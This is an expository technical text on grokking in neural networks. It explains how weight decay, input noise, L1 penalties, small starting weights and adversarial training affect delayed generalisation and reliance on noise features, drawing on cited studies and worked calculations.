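The calculation applies to plain gradient descent and to AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, point out that for optimisers like Adam, adding a penalty to the loss is not equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. Ordinary Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with everything else, so a weight of 0.05 with no other gradient would almost vanish within a few hundred steps, far too soon to explain a late gain.

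The same shrinkage can cause grokking. In the linear regression model of *To Grok Grokking*, 100 training examples span only 100 of 1,000 dimensions. Gradient descent quickly fits the examples in those dimensions, while the weights in the other 900 shrink only by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the paper's bounds imply that the training error becomes small within about 1,500 steps and that the test error stays large for at least 12,000. Test examples vary in all 1,000 dimensions, so the leftover weights cause errors on clean data. If test examples had no component in the other 900 dimensions, the same process would affect only robustness.

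### From fixed features to learned ones

Weight decay can also change which features a network uses. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that networks can switch suddenly from fixed features to margin maximisation, as Hu describes. They studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The starting weights are a fixed set of values multiplied by a large number α.

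With such large weights, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training set, so the features stay fixed. Meanwhile, weight decay reduces the starting weights to about αe^(−λt) of their unscaled values. This factor reaches 1 at time

t = (ln α)/λ.

After that, small changes of direction no longer suffice, and the network has to learn new features.

For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes at a time of about 4,600, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.01, that is about 460,000 steps. Reducing weight decay tenfold multiplies this time by ten, while increasing α tenfold adds only 2,300.

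Lyu and colleagues tested the switch on a diagonal linear network with 100,000 inputs, three of which determined the label. They trained it on 256 examples, so noise inputs outnumbered examples by about 390 to one. Before the switch, the network finds the ordinary max-margin classifier, for which the standard generalisation guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 3 × 100,000. After the switch, it finds a sparser solution, for which the number is proportional to 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. Test accuracy rose to 100% after the switch. Networks can therefore stop relying on noise even when noise inputs greatly outnumber examples, if the signal is sparse and the late phase of training favours sparse solutions.

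The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and describes the limit of very large α. But a ReLU network trained on modular addition behaved similarly. It fitted the training set within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped after about ten times as many steps. Its learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001 would halve an unused weight every 3.5 million steps, which is consistent with that delay.

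### Efficient and inefficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why weight decay might favour the signal. They call a network's internal mechanisms circuits, and consider a circuit more efficient if it produces a larger score for the same weight norm. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store more, while a generalising circuit stays about as efficient because it already handles new examples. Above some critical dataset size, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts weight to it. Grokking occurs if the network also learns this circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

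The theory predicted two effects that Varma and colleagues then observed. A network that had grokked lost its test accuracy when they continued training it on a dataset much smaller than the critical size. Another network, trained on a dataset near the critical size, generalised late but reached only 83% test accuracy. A network could presumably lose its robustness to noise in the same way if it were trained further on a small dataset.

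In the two-cluster model with 10,000 noise dimensions and μ = 6, the critical size is p/μ² ≈ 278 training examples. Giving every training example a score of 1 requires weights with a squared norm of 1/μ², or 0.028, using the signal alone, and n/p using memorised noise alone. The two norms are equal at the critical size. With 100 examples, n/p is 0.01, so memorising noise requires a smaller norm.

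A linear classifier shifts gradually from noise to signal as examples are added, with no abrupt switch at that point. The minimum-norm solution divides the score between signal and noise in inverse proportion to the squared weight norm each would need to produce the whole score alone. The noise share is 74% at 100 examples, as found earlier, and 50% at 278, and it keeps falling after that.

In a model by Varma and colleagues, weight decay either shrinks the less efficient circuit or removes it, depending on the number of layers, κ. Multiplying a circuit's output by w multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ). If the two circuits share no weights, their squared norms add up and the penalty on each grows as w^(2/κ). With one layer, a small contribution from either circuit adds almost no penalty, so the best solution uses both. With more than two layers, the penalty rises fastest when a circuit first starts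 to contribute, so relying on a single circuit gives a lower total penalty.

In sparse parity, separate neurons store the memorised noise, while in the XOR task the same neurons can store both signal and noise. This may explain why weight decay removes the noise in sparse parity but only partly removes it in the XOR task.

According to the theory, the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero. Weaker decay should only lengthen the delay. Pearce and colleagues found that some networks trained on parity never stopped memorising when decay was weak, but those runs may have been too short.

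### Predicting the delay

Several studies from 2026 attempt to predict how long grokking takes. Truong and colleagues derive a delay proportional to

(1/(ηλ))·log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²),

where the two norms are those of all the network's weights when it has memorised the training set and after it has generalised. The reasoning is the same as for unused weights, since exponential shrinkage takes logarithmic time to cover a given ratio. In their modular arithmetic experiments, the ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηλ = 0.001 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 2,000 to 3,400 steps. Their method for predicting the delay at the moment of memorisation was off by 35% on average.

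The loss keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay shrinks them. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), but in its experiments with small transformers and AdamW, the squared weight norm fell at only about a quarter of the rate that decay alone would produce.

Other measurements show a weaker dependence on weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to generalise scaled as λ^(−0.64) with weight decay and η^(−0.50) with learning rate in 297 runs that grokked. A tenfold increase in weight decay would shorten the wait by a factor of 4.4 instead of 10. The fit pooled runs with different widths and dataset sizes, and explained 73% of the variation.

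The experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the weight norm above the critical value at which networks normally grok. The delay grew as about the 7.5th power of the norm, so doubling the norm made the delay about 180 times longer. This need not contradict the logarithmic law, because a network whose norm cannot shrink has to find the general rule in some other way.

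These laws concern clean accuracy, and they work less well on sparse parity, where researchers can see networks drop their noise inputs. Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of 15 parity runs, and the weight norm rose instead of falling. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the delay at high norms did not fully carry over to parity.

The length of a delay also does not identify its cause. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features and models that learn new ones share the 1/(ηλ) timescale. If robustness rises after about that many steps, the network may have learned better features or only lost its unused weights.

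Another explanation is that the network has to wait for a chance event. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* studies deep linear networks that weight decay traps in a poor solution. The randomness of small training batches eventually pushes the network over a barrier to a better solution, and the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the randomness. Delays differed by a factor of 100 depending on where the researchers trapped the networks. If this explanation is right, smaller batches should shorten the delay, whereas steady shrinkage should take about the same number of steps at any batch size. Humayun and colleagues found that larger batches made robustness appear earlier, but they trained without weight decay, so their result does not show which explanation is right.

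### Which penalties remove the noise weights

In the two-cluster model, we can calculate how each change to training affects the noise weights. With 100 examples, 10,000 noise dimensions and μ = 6, noise accounts for 73% of the training score after training without a penalty.

Weight decay shrinks every weight but hardly changes their relative sizes, because the solution stays close to a multiple of the examples' average at any penalty strength. The noise share stays between 73% and 74%, and shifting an input by about 3.6 along the noise still flips a typical prediction.

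With more data, strong weight decay can reduce robustness. With 10,000 examples, very strong decay returns the classifier to the plain average, so the shift needed to harm it falls from 76 to 36.

Adding random noise to every input during training has the same effect as weight decay if the loss is the squared error. Suppose the classifier should output the label y for the input x, and each step adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input. On average, the loss becomes

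(y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖².

The second term is a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input therefore has the same effect as weight decay of 0.01 when the loss is half the squared error. The added noise penalises signal weights and noise weights equally, so their ratio stays the same.

The equivalence extends beyond linear models. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) credits Bishop with proving in 1995 that training with weak input noise is essentially equivalent to penalizing how strongly the output responds to the input. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) showed that for networks with random, fixed features, training on many noisy copies of the data acts as a weighted penalty on squared weights.

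The outcome is different if the added noise affects only the irrelevant inputs, because the penalty then applies only to the noise weights. A signal weight of 1/μ and noise weights of zero fit every example perfectly with zero penalty, so this is the best solution for any positive σ.

This solution no longer holds when some labels are flipped, because the signal cannot fit those labels. With 5% of labels flipped, a similar calculation shows that the classifier keeps using the irrelevant inputs to fit them until the added noise has a standard deviation of about 10, ten times the natural variation. Replacing the irrelevant inputs with fresh random values at every step would work better, because those inputs could then not identify a training example and weights on them could not reduce the loss.

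Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, derived the corresponding rule for nonlinear models that fit their training data: noise confined to certain directions penalises the gradient only in those directions. They added noise only along the curved surface on which their data lay, which leaves weights in unused directions untouched. In high dimensions, ordinary Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to such a surface, so it mostly reduces sensitivity to unused directions. If noise augmentation makes an image network more robust, much of the gain may therefore come from reducing leftover weights and not from forgetting examples.

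### Penalties that favour few inputs

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of absolute weights, and its effect depends on how the signal is spread over the inputs. If the signal occupies a single input, a weight of 1/6 on that input gives every example a score of 1. By a standard estimate for random Gaussian data, reaching the same score with noise alone requires absolute weights that sum to about 3.5. This is about 20 times the sum needed with the signal, and the best solution sets every noise weight to exactly zero.

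Rotating the data so that the signal is spread evenly over all 10,001 inputs doesn't change the result of a penalty on squared weights, but it raises the total absolute weight needed for the signal to √10,001/6, or about 17. Fitting the examples through noise then takes less absolute weight than fitting them through the signal, and more than three quarters of the training score comes from noise.

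Lyu and colleagues demonstrated a failure they call misgrokking. They trained a diagonal network on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction. Test accuracy reached 100% early in training. It then fell to nearly 50% after training entered its late phase, which favours a small sum of absolute weights. Switching from fixed to learned features can therefore increase reliance on noise as well as reduce it.

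| Change to training | Noise share of the training score |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Weight decay | 73–74% |
| Gaussian noise on every input, squared loss | 73–74% |
| Gaussian noise on irrelevant inputs only, squared loss | 0 |
| L1 penalty, signal on one input | 0 |
| L1 penalty, signal spread over all inputs | more than 75% |

Small starting weights alone can have an effect like that of an L1 penalty. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives exactly which solution a diagonal linear network reaches when it fits its training data under squared loss. This solution minimises a quantity that depends on the starting scale α. The quantity is close to the sum of squared weights when α is large, and approaches the sum of absolute weights as α approaches zero.

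If r of d inputs carry the signal, the network can generalise from a number of examples proportional to r·log d when its starting weights are small, but needs a number proportional to d when they are large. For 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, r·log d is only about 46. However, Woodworth and colleagues found that getting close to the sparse solution can require exponentially small starting weights, which may make training impractical. Deeper versions of the network moved towards sparse solutions more readily.

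In regression, the final solution depends on the scale of the starting weights, so longer training does not make it sparser. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that in classification the scores keep growing and the final solution does not depend on that scale. A network with large starting weights can therefore behave like a fixed-feature model for a long time and still eventually become sparse. Lyu and colleagues observed something similar on modular addition, where a network without weight decay gradually reached perfect generalisation. In principle, noise weights could disappear late in training even without weight decay.

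### Experiments with noisy training

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested whether noisy inputs shorten the delay before generalisation. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel of MNIST images and to the embeddings of the two numbers in addition modulo 113. They reduced the noise's standard deviation as training accuracy rose, from 0.06 to 0.03 on MNIST and from 0.5 to 0.4 on addition. Both networks generalised sooner than without noise.

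On the addition task, noise may have helped by making the network treat a + b and b + a alike. An ordinary network gave different answers for the two orders, even on training examples, until it grokked. A network trained with noisy inputs learned to give the same answer soon after fitting the training set. When Tan and Huang directly penalised differences between the two orders, the network generalised even faster. The benefit of noisy inputs may therefore not depend on removing noise features, since this task has none.

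Tan and Huang also measured how much random noise of standard deviation 0.04 changed the outputs of normally trained networks on their training examples. The change shrank after training accuracy reached 100%. Falling output scores cannot explain the decline on MNIST, where Tan and Huang used squared-error loss. But they added noise to every pixel, and most of the decline may have come from pixels that are always black.

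Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, used a related method that randomly replaces some of the tokens in each training input and penalises the network for the resulting changes in its output probabilities. This requires one extra pass through the network per training step.

| Task | Effect of the stability penalty |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | generalises after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500 |
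| Parity of 2 or 3 bits out of 10 to 100, some labels flipped | about 35% faster |
| Predicting the next token on WikiText-2 | high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps |

On modular addition, the number of steps falls by 27%, which Haris and colleagues describe as a 36% acceleration. All three results concern how quickly the networks generalise. The parity task has up to 98 irrelevant bits, so testing saved copies of the network on inputs with only those bits replaced would show whether the penalty also removes noise features.

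The stability measurements during training are more informative about late robustness. On WikiText-2, the ordinary language model became less stable as training went on, while the model with the penalty stayed stable. The ordinary model's decline is the opposite of a late gain in robustness, but some of the replaced tokens carry signal, and a model that learns to use more of the text should respond to them. Stability also fell as the network learned parity, because changing any relevant bit changes the correct answer.

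Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, can test how robust a network is to disruption inside it. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a small network on addition modulo 53 without dropout and used dropout only when testing saved copies of the network.

| Passes through the training data | Test accuracy under dropout |
|---|---|
| up to about 500 | close to zero at every dropout rate |
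| 1,000 | beginning to rise, but falls even at low dropout rates |
| 1,500 | almost unaffected below a rate of 0.2, with no large drop until 0.5 |

The network became tolerant of missing neurons at about the time it generalised. At a dropout rate of 0.3, the variation between repeated tests peaked during the transition and then fell almost to zero. Because dropout disturbs hidden neurons rather than inputs, the test cannot show whether robustness to input noise came at the same time.

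### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training can remove noise weights, depending on how the attack is limited. If the attack may shift the input by a total distance of up to ε, the worst shift lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the norm of its weights. This reduces every example's margin equally, so the same direction still gives the widest margin. Li and Li cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that standard and adversarial training reach the same max-margin direction on Gaussian clusters under such attacks. In the two-cluster model with 100 examples, the noise share would therefore stay at 73%.

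If the attack may instead change each input number by up to ε, the damage depends on the sum of absolute weights, as an L1 penalty does. In the same example, with the signal on a single input, every noise weight becomes zero once ε exceeds about 0.29, because the attack can then use a noise input to reduce the margin by more than that input can add in training. The signal has a strength of 6, far above this threshold, so it keeps a nonzero weight.

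This result depends on every example having the same amount of signal. In experiments by Donhauser and colleagues, the amount varied between examples, and adversarially trained classifiers kept using irrelevant inputs.

Adversarial training can also make a network more robust by changing which signal features it relies on, without requiring it to forget any noise. Li and Li proved that, in their patch model, adversarial training suppresses the many weak features and strengthens the few strong ones, though both kinds carry information about the label. In each training step, they altered the examples by one large gradient step, limiting the change to about the size of a weak feature. This can erase the weak features but not the strong ones, so the network can no longer rely on weak features to reduce the loss.
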